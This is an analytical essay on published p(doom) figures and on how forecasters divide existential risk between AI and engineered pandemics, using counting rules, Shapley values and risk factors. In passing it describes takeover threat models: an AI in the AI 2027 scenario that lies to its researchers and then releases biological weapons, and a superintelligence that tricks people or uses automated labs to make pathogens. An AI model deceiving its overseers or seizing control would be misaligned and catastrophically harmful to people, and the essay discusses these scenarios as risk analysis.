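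These percentages are shares of the votes for the most likely cause, not shares of the risk. If every model had assigned 55% of the risk to loss of control and 45% to malicious use, loss of control would have received every vote. A scenario in which an AI system rebels and releases a pathogen would also fall under loss of control, so any number of the votes in the 88% could be for AI-initiated pandemics. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and he thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

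### What named people mean by p(doom)

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several prominent people then repeated or revised their own probability estimates. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports the estimate from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects other estimates, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives two at the extremes.

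| Person | Probability | Outcome and period | Published | On biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | All humans killed, within a decade | September 2026 | Names viruses as one means of many |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction, within a decade | September 2026 | No share given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | "Catastrophic outcome", no period | Cited by Axios after Coxon's resignation | Fears misuse by people of average ability |
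| Elon Musk | About 20% | p(doom), no period | Cited by Axios after Coxon's resignation | No share given |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99%; later citation 99.99% | Existential catastrophe, no period | 2025; Axios after Coxon's resignation | No share given |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe, no period | 2025 | No share given |

Axios notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Amodei's "catastrophic outcome" could be wider still. The periods matter too. Hinton's 10% looks the same as Ord's one in ten for unaligned AI, but Ord's covers a hundred years. If a 10% risk recurred every decade, the chance over a century would be

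1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Hinton probably doesn't believe that, since he may expect the danger to pass or be resolved one way or the other. But he is far more worried about the next ten years than anyone who spreads a one-in-ten probability evenly over a century. He told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, and he has called such numbers gut feelings.

Hinton comes closest to naming the means. In the same BBC interview he said that AI could design "very nasty viruses, biological viruses, as well as computer viruses". He also mentioned cyberattacks, the chaos that AI could cause merely by talking to people, and "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to", but he didn't rank the possibilities.

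The most recent warnings are often more urgent but less exact. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who once called his 10% a made-up number, now sits on OpenAI's board. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, expected AI that had rapidly improved itself to "very quickly develop novel weapons" and defeat humanity easily. Neither gave a probability, and the weapons Cotra described need not be biological. Mother Jones also reports that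 most people, even in AI safety circles, put such extreme risks a few years away, not months.

People with the same p(doom) can also have different kinds of biological risk in mind. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes one camp of experts who see AI as a controllable tool and give low probabilities, and another who see it as an uncontrollable agent and give high ones. The first camp should expect most AI-related pandemics to be attacks by people using AI, while the second should expect AI itself to initiate many of them. A forecaster who moved from the first camp to the second could raise her total estimate tenfold while the biological share rose, fell or stayed the same.

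### Why biology keeps coming up

Axios journalists have asked almost every AI leader they meet in private which AI risk worries them most. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), nearly all the leaders name a killer pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop, used in an AI-assisted attack before governments and companies have perfected detection and prevention. Axios calls this scenario plausible but not likely. The risk that worries the leaders most need not make up the largest part of their p(doom).

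For an AI system trying to kill people, a pathogen would have two advantages over other weapons. It reproduces, so a small release can do great harm, and it leaves power stations and data centres standing. Pamlin and Armstrong gave intact infrastructure as a reason why survivors of a pandemic would recover, but an AI system would also need it to keep running. People maintain the power stations at present, so this second advantage would apply only once machines could do that work. An AI system that killed everyone before then would soon lose its electricity.

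The AI system would also need someone or something to do the physical work. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues a much smarter system could trick a person into doing it, since scientists already take advice from AI about their experiments. Nate Soares, who thinks superhuman AI would most likely lead to everyone's death, suggests the system could use automated laboratories instead.

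Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that a design would turn into a working pathogen so easily. He argues that biological work depends on many conditions being right at once, and that if a design were enough, developing drugs would be easy too. The randomised trial with novices supports his view for mid-2025 models, which did not detectably help beginners complete the core laboratory tasks. It provides little evidence about the kind of system Larsen and Soares describe, which is far more capable than any expert.

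Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that predictions of doom can't be proved or disproved, and Scripps News complains that the details are sparse. People who give high estimates reply that the vagueness is unavoidable. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a superintelligent system would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan a human can come up with. Similarly, a weak chess player can be sure that she will lose to a champion without knowing which piece will deliver checkmate.

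If engineered pathogens are only one example of how AI could cause extinction, how often they are mentioned is poor evidence of their share of the risk. Speakers who must give an example choose one their audience can picture, and pandemics are familiar. The estimates are also harder to test, because showing that pathogens wouldn't work would refute only that example.

### RAND's three routes and the ending of AI 2027

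The RAND Corporation's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, separately examines whether AI could contribute to extinction through nuclear war, pathogens, or malicious geoengineering, which means altering the climate to do harm. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the researchers found that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity by itself at present, but that it could cause great devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

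ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, said in an interview that he considers extinction caused by AI possible but extremely difficult, and pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. The RAND team didn't put a probability on any of the three. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes pandemics and nuclear war as "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". This treats pandemics as a separate danger from AI, although his colleagues had studied pathogens as one of the means AI might use.

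*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Larsen and others about the next few years of AI development. It has two endings, depending on whether a fictional company slows down after discovering that its AI has been lying to its researchers. In the ending where the race continues, the AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030, and most people die. In the passage that Cityview (2025) quotes, a few people survive in bunkers and on submarines. Ord named similarly remote people as an obstacle to extinction by disease, as did Millett and Snyder-Beattie.

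The passage on the weapons carries no probability, and the scenario's detail shouldn't be mistaken for one. Each added detail makes a story more vivid and less likely. Suppose that a reader gave a 20% chance to AI systems taking over, a 50% chance that they would then kill nearly everyone, a 40% chance that they would use pathogens to do it, and a 10% chance that this would happen in 2030. The full story would have a probability of

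0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4%

while her probability for a takeover of any kind would be fifty times higher. A doubt about the pathogen concerns only one of these factors.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputed that factor in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that if governments sequenced viruses widely and in real time, an attack could hardly reach the whole world undetected, and that a world as technically advanced as the scenario's should be able to deploy such defences quickly. The LessWrong post replies that he relies on defensive technology in a world that already contains a hostile superintelligence, which could choose another method.

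How much the disagreement changes the estimates depends on whether an AI system that failed with a pathogen would succeed by other means. Suppose that the risk from AI is 10%, that half of it comes from pathogens, and that Buterin's defences would stop nine pathogen attacks in ten. If an AI system has no alternative once its attack is stopped, the biological part falls from 5% to 0.5% and the total to 5.5%. If it always finds another way, the total stays at 10% and pathogens account for only a twentieth of it. Better defences against disease lower the biological share in both cases, but they make humanity much safer from AI only in the first.

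### Bounds without a breakdown

No one appears to have published human forecasters' estimates of existential catastrophe from AI broken down by means. The MIT survey of AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), comes closest, but its threshold was far below extinction and it gives no separate figure for biological attacks. These could fall under either of two categories. One, as described in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, combines cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers dangerous abilities that AI systems might acquire, including weapons development.

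Published totals still set limits. Let *A* be a forecaster's probability of catastrophe from AI, *E* her probability of the same outcome from engineered pathogens, and *B* the probability of a catastrophe that is both. *B* can't be larger than either of the other two. If she also gives a probability *T* for the outcome from any cause, the union of the two can't exceed it, so

*A* + *E* − *T* ≤ *B* ≤ the smaller of *A* and *E*

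Ord's figures give a lower limit of 10% + 3.3% − 16.7%, which is negative and therefore useless, since no probability can be below zero. The medians from the 2022 tournament and the Oxford survey also give negative limits. A forecaster could give any of these sets of numbers and still believe that AI will never use a pathogen.

The upper limit is more informative:

| Estimates | AI | Engineered pathogens | Largest possible biological share of the AI figure |
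|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | One third |
| Metaculus community in 2025, near-extinction by 2100 | 2.6% | 0.64% | One quarter |
| Tournament experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | One third |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | One in 38 |

These limits hold only if the forecasters counted pathogens released by AI systems in the second column. If Ord meant his pandemic estimate to cover only human attackers, all of his one-in-ten estimate for AI could come from pathogens. The limit from the experts' row is weaker still, because different people supplied the two numbers. The AI Impacts surveys and the individual p(doom) figures include no matching estimate for pathogens, so the biological part of a 10% answer could be anything from zero to nearly 10%.

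A forecaster's ranking of the possible means can set a lower limit on pathogens' share of the risk, which a total alone can't. If a forecaster thinks there are only *n* possible means and that pathogens are the most likely, pathogens must account for at least 1/*n* of the risk. With RAND's three routes, that would be a third. Hinton's "countless other ways" removes the limit, because the most likely of a thousand means may account for only slightly more than one-thousandth of the risk.

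Comparing the totals can also reveal inconsistent beliefs. A reader who accepts Hinton's 10% for the next decade and thinks a third of that risk would come through pathogens must also accept a 3.3% chance of extinction by an AI-made pandemic by 2036. That is about equal to Ord's one in thirty for all engineered pandemics until 2120. She can accept both estimates only if she thinks that human attackers and the following 84 years add almost no risk, or that Ord left attacks by AI systems out of his pandemic figure.

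## Crediting a pandemic to AI, to biotechnology or to both

To add a forecaster's probability for AI to her probability for engineered pandemics, a reader needs to know how she counted pandemics that involve both. Few published estimates make this clear. She could follow any of at least four rules, and switching between them can move much of her probability from one heading to the other without changing how likely she thinks any event is.

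### Four rules

The simplest rule is to classify a catastrophe by what killed people. Every pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen then counts as an engineered pandemic, not an AI catastrophe, no matter who released the pathogen or what software they used. Only catastrophes that AI causes in other ways, such as by seizing control of governments or weapons, count as AI catastrophes. Investigators could apply this rule with little more than a sample of the pathogen, but it would make AI look safe even if AI systems were releasing the pathogens.

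A forecaster can also credit a catastrophe to whoever intended it. Under this rule, an AI-initiated attack is credited to AI, even if people did the laboratory work without knowing its purpose. Brennan (2019), for example, describes a misaligned AI that commissions a laboratory to make a pandemic in *Combination existential risks*. An AI-assisted attack is credited to the human attackers, even if a chatbot supplied nearly all the knowledge, and so is an attack in which somebody orders an AI system to kill everyone and the system does the rest. Aird listed such obedient systems separately from disobedient ones in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. The rule cannot classify accidents, such as a pathogen escaping after AI tools encourage a laboratory to take on riskier work, because nobody intended the result.

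The principal-cause rule assigns each catastrophe to the one cause judged most responsible. In an AI-initiated attack, that cause is AI. In an AI-assisted attack, it depends on how much the attacker needed AI. A virologist who used a chatbot to save a few weeks would probably have managed without it, but a novice might have achieved nothing without it. Metaculus users have to make this judgment without guidance, because the site's wording relies on the word "principally" and doesn't define it.

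The last method estimates AI's attributable share, which is the part of the risk that would vanish if AI did not exist. It credits AI with all the attacks that AI initiates, and with those AI-assisted attacks that would otherwise have failed or never begun. It is also the only method that credits AI with speeding up biology in general. In his 2024 lecture, Ord gave the example of protein structures. Biologists had determined about 50,000 when he wrote his book, and DeepMind's AlphaFold system has since been used to publish 200 million. He saw no direct effect on existential risk, but years of such tools might let an attacker in 2060 do something that would otherwise have been impossible until 2080, even if she never used AI herself. AI can also help people develop vaccines and detect outbreaks. If that prevented more pandemics than AI enabled, AI's share of the risk would be negative.

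| Rule | AI-initiated attack | AI-assisted attack | AI speeds up biology, and an attack or accident follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Biotechnology | Biotechnology | Biotechnology |
| Intention | AI | Human attackers | Human attackers, or nobody if it was an accident |
| Principal cause | AI | Depends on how much the attackers needed AI | Biotechnology |
| Attributable share | AI, and mostly biotechnology too | Both, as far as each was needed | Both, as far as each was needed |

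### The same forecast under each rule

Suppose that a forecaster holds the following beliefs about existential catastrophe this century. The numbers are invented.

| Catastrophe | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| AI-initiated pandemic | 1% |
| AI-assisted attack with a pathogen | 2% |
| Attack with a pathogen, without AI | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by other means | 4% |
| **Total** | **8%** |

She assumes that only one of these can happen, so the four lines add up. She also assumes that in the last line the AI systems act against human wishes. Her estimate of the risk from AI is 7% if she counts every case that involves it, and her estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics is 4% if she counts all of them. Adding the two estimates gives 11%, because both include the 3% for pandemics that involve AI.

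| Rule | AI | Engineered pandemics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case that involves it | 7% | 4% | 11% |
| Means | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Intention | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Principal cause, if attackers outweigh their AI tools | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Attributable share | 6.5% | 3.5% | 10% |

The last row needs two more invented numbers. If a quarter of the AI-assisted attacks would have succeeded without AI, removing AI would lower the probability of existential catastrophe by 1 + 1.5 + 4 = 6.5 percentage points. If the AI systems behind the AI-initiated pandemics would have caused an existential catastrophe some other way half the time, removing engineered pathogens would lower it by 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 3.5 points.

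A forecaster who judged AI to be the principal cause of every AI-assisted attack would report 7% for AI and 1% for engineered pandemics. Her AI figure could therefore equal her pandemic figure or be seven times as high, depending only on how she counts. Such differences in counting may explain part of the difference between forecasters' ratios.

Double-counting can at most double the total, since a catastrophe can appear only once under AI and once under engineered pandemics. For the published figures, the error would usually be smaller. If every pandemic in Ord's one in thirty also involved AI, and he had included them all in his one in ten for AI, the combined risk would be 10% instead of 13.3%. In the same extreme case, the tournament experts' combined extinction risk would be 3% instead of 4%.

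The forecaster could avoid the error by reporting 4% for AI alone, 1% for engineered pandemics alone and 3% for catastrophes involving both. These figures would also be more useful for deciding what to do. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of discussion notes on Ord's book, quotes his advice that, when risks are equally tractable, the world should spend on each in proportion to its contribution to the total. The forecaster would give AI half the money under the means rule and five-eighths under the principal-cause rule. But the 2% from AI-assisted attacks belongs in both budgets, because these attacks can be stopped either by companies that screen DNA orders or by AI companies that keep their models from helping.

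### Why shares can add up to more than 100%

The two entries in the last row of the table can add up to 125% of the risk because the same catastrophe can count towards both. Epidemiologists have long dealt with this kind of overlap. In their standard account, which Kenneth Rothman set out in *Causes* (1976), a case of disease occurs once a complete set of contributing causes is in place. If any one of those causes were missing, that case would not occur, so the whole case counts towards the share of every cause in the set.

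Smoking and asbestos are the textbook example, since together they cause more lung cancer than one would expect from adding their separate effects. Here are some round numbers for illustration:

| Workers | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|
| Exposed to neither | 10 |
| Exposed to asbestos only | 50 |
| Smokers only | 100 |
| Exposed to both | 500 |

If the workers exposed to both had never smoked, their death rate would have been 50, so smoking's share is 90%. If they had smoked but avoided asbestos, it would have been 100, so asbestos's share is 80%. The shares add up to 170% because 360 of the 500 deaths needed both causes and count towards each. Each share is still useful in practice, because it is the fraction of deaths that ending that exposure alone would prevent.

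An AI-assisted attack similarly needs people who want it, help from AI, the techniques of modern biology and defences that fail. If removing any one of the four would have prevented the attack, each has a share of 100%, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Biotechnology's share could easily be as high as the 80% for AI that follows from the 2025 survey of experts, because many of the same epidemics would have been impossible without techniques for making or altering viruses.

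The shares add up if the causes are removed one after another. In the invented example, removing AI first eliminates 6.5%, and removing engineered pathogens then eliminates the remaining 1.5%. In the opposite order, engineered pathogens account for 3.5% and AI for 4.5%. Both orders total 8%, but the cause removed first is credited with the 2% that needs both. Averaging the two orders gives 5.5% for AI and 2.5% for biotechnology. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide the gains from cooperation among partners.

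The Shapley value avoids double-counting and the argument over which cause was the main one, but the forecaster has to estimate what would happen in a world without AI and in a world without engineered pathogens. Both worlds become harder to imagine as the technologies spread. By 2090, nearly all laboratory work may depend on AI in some way, so AI's share of any laboratory disaster could be close to 100%, which would be uninformative.

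### AI as a risk factor

Ord's book offers a way to report such influences without giving them a separate row. He calls something a risk factor if it makes existential catastrophe more likely by raising other risks, even if it could not cause one itself. He adapted the idea from research on the global burden of disease, in which researchers divide ill health among diseases but also estimate how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked.

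Ord's main example is war between great powers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that ruling it out for the next century would remove something like a tenth of all existential risk. A tenth of his one-in-six total is about 1.7 percentage points, which is more than most rows of his table. The rows for other dangers already include this risk, so adding a row for great-power war would count it twice. Ord said the contributions of risk factors don't have to add to one, because once one factor is eliminated, eliminating another has less risk left to remove.

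AI is a risk factor when it helps human attackers. In the 2024 lecture, Ord described language models as speeding up a spread of dangerous skills that was already under way. His table also lists AI as a direct risk, but something can be both. Ord put climate change at one in 1,000 as a direct risk, and guessed that it adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point as a risk factor. When an AI system initiates the attack, AI is the direct risk and biotechnology is the risk factor, because it gives a hostile system one more means of attack.

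How much a risk factor adds depends on three numbers:

added risk = chance that the factor is present × (multiplier − 1) × risk without it

Ord was sceptical of many stories in which one disaster worsens another, because the product tends to be tiny. He sketched a one-in-20 chance of extreme climate change that makes some other danger ten times as likely. If the other danger is a natural pandemic that ends humanity's prospects, which he put at one in 10,000, the sum is

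0.05 × 9 × 0.01% = 0.0045%

This objection does not apply to AI, which already exists, so the chance that it is present is 1. Engineered pandemics are also a far larger risk to multiply. Suppose they would carry a 2.2% risk without AI, and that AI raises it by half. AI then adds 1 × 0.5 × 2.2% = 1.1%, over 200 times as much as in the climate example, and brings the total to Ord's 3.3%. The multiplier of 1.5 is invented, and Ord has not given one. A multiplier below 1 would make AI what he calls a security factor, something that lowers existential risk.

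Ord called the concept of a risk factor dangerous, because people could use it to justify whatever work they already wanted to do. Education, for example, probably affects every existential risk a little. The case for AI as a risk factor for pandemics is more specific about who gains an ability and what they could do with it, but the size of the effect still depends on the multiplier.

### How the published estimates count

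| Estimate | AI-initiated pandemic | AI-assisted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pamlin and Armstrong | AI | AI, and perhaps synthetic biology as well |
| Fodor | AI | Engineered pandemics |
| Ord | Probably AI | Engineered pandemics |
| Metaculus, shares by cause | Probably AI | Probably biotechnology |
| 2022 tournament | Both | Engineered pathogens, and AI too if the attackers needed it |
| Snyder-Beattie | Biological catastrophe | Biological catastrophe |
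| 2025 survey | Hardly covered | Human-caused epidemic, with AI's addition measured separately |

Snyder-Beattie's wording amounts to the means rule, Fodor's chain of conditions amounts to the intention rule, and the Metaculus wording amounts to the principal-cause rule. In the tournament, the pathogen questions followed the means rule, while the AI questions probably used a "but for" test, which is close to an attributable share. The forecaster in the invented example would have answered 4% for engineered pathogens and 6.5% for AI, which add up to 10.5%, even though she followed the instructions and put the total at 8%.

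Ord's labels leave it unclear how to classify a pandemic started by AI, but he has said that existential risks are usually divided by principal cause, which suggests classifying it under AI. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that an existential catastrophe happens when humanity loses its potential, which can be well before anyone dies. If an AI system took irreversible control in 2050 and released a pathogen in 2060, the catastrophe would date from 2050, and the pandemic would be one of its consequences. The classification is harder if an AI system releases the pathogen in order to take control. The pandemic is then the point at which humanity loses its potential, and only the division by principal cause puts it under AI.

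But counting rules account for little of the disagreement about engineered pandemics. In the invented example, they change the figure at most from 1% to 4%, whereas Ord's estimate is 17,000 times Fodor's. They matter more when comparing AI with pandemics, where the published ratios are often between 2 and 4.

### Ord's rows and his one in six

The rows of Ord's table add up to 19.0%, more than his total of one in six (16.7%). In the interview, Wiblin said that everything adds up to one in six, but he had rounded the remaining dangers to "about 1 in 30 or 1 in 20". The sum is 16.9% with one in 30 and 18.6% with one in 20. Ord did not comment on the addition.

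A reader might suspect that Ord had counted AI-made pandemics in two rows and corrected for it in the total. His book gives a different reason for not simply adding risks. He expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks", in a passage that *Open questions* quotes. According to the notes, he also recommends a check, which is to assume that the risks are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated, and compare the results. For his own table, the check gives these totals:

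| Assumption | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Fully anti-correlated: no two dangers would strike in the same future | 19.0% |
| Independent | 17.8% |
| Fully correlated: the smaller dangers would strike only where the largest does | 10% |
| Ord's published total | 16.7% |

Here, a danger "strikes" if it would end humanity's prospects, assuming nothing else had already done so. Ord's total lies between the results for independent and fully correlated dangers, as expected if he is right that they are positively correlated.

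But the correlation would have to be fairly strong to explain the whole difference. Suppose that powerful AI arrives in half of all futures, where the risk is 20% from AI and 5.67% from engineered pandemics, and that in the other half the risk is zero from AI and 1% from pandemics. The averages match Ord's 10% and 3.3%. The two risks would combine to 13.0% if they were independent, and they combine to 12.8% with the shared dependence on AI. That accounts for 0.2 points of the 1.2-point gap between the independent total and Ord's.

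Rounding can explain the rest. A risk of 17.8% is one in 5.6, which rounds to one in six. Since "one in six" could be rounded from anything between 15.4% and 18.2%, the gap between the total and the sum of the rows could be 0.8 to 3.6 points. The top of that range is larger than the entire row for engineered pandemics, so the sum can't show whether AI-made pandemics are counted in one row or two.

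### Attacks that nobody counts

The opposite error is to leave AI-assisted attacks out of both the AI and the biotechnology estimates. This can happen when one specialist estimates only the risk of an AI system escaping control, and another estimates biological risk by projecting forward the record of past weapons programmes and terrorist groups, none of which had AI. Each could reasonably suppose that the other had covered chatbots helping terrorists.

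With the invented numbers, the AI specialist would report 5% and the biology specialist 1%. Their sum of 6% leaves out the 2% risk from AI-assisted attacks, a quarter of the 8% total. Double-counting can at most double a total, but an omission can lower it by any proportion. If AI-assisted attacks carried a risk of 20%, the two specialists' estimates would still add up to 6%, and the total would be 26%.

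This error could affect some published figures. Aird notes in his database that Fodor's 0.05% for AI covers only one route to catastrophe and leaves out misuse and competition between powerful AI systems. Fodor doesn't discuss help from AI in his pandemic estimate either. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculations don't account for it because they project past rates. Respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey could have counted AI-assisted attacks as engineered pandemics, but language models that answer questions about virology did not exist then, and few respondents can have given these attacks much probability.

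A rule that assigns AI-assisted attacks to biotechnology doesn't ensure that the biotechnology figure includes them, because a forecaster who has never thought about such attacks gives them no probability under any heading. The tournament's superforecasters may not have considered such attacks. They were free to count any engineered pathogen, but they gave their last answers on pathogens within a few months of ChatGPT's release.

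Ord's table could have the same gap on the AI side. In *Some thoughts*, Aird distinguished four kinds of AI system: those that don't try to do what their operators want, those that try but make catastrophic mistakes, those that faithfully serve a malicious operator, and those that serve what people mistakenly believe they value. He tentatively thought that all four could contribute substantially, and that none seemed more important than the other three combined. If he is right, and Ord's one in ten covers only the first kind, then the other three add at least another 10%. AI's total would then be at least 20%, higher than Ord's one in six for all existential risks combined.
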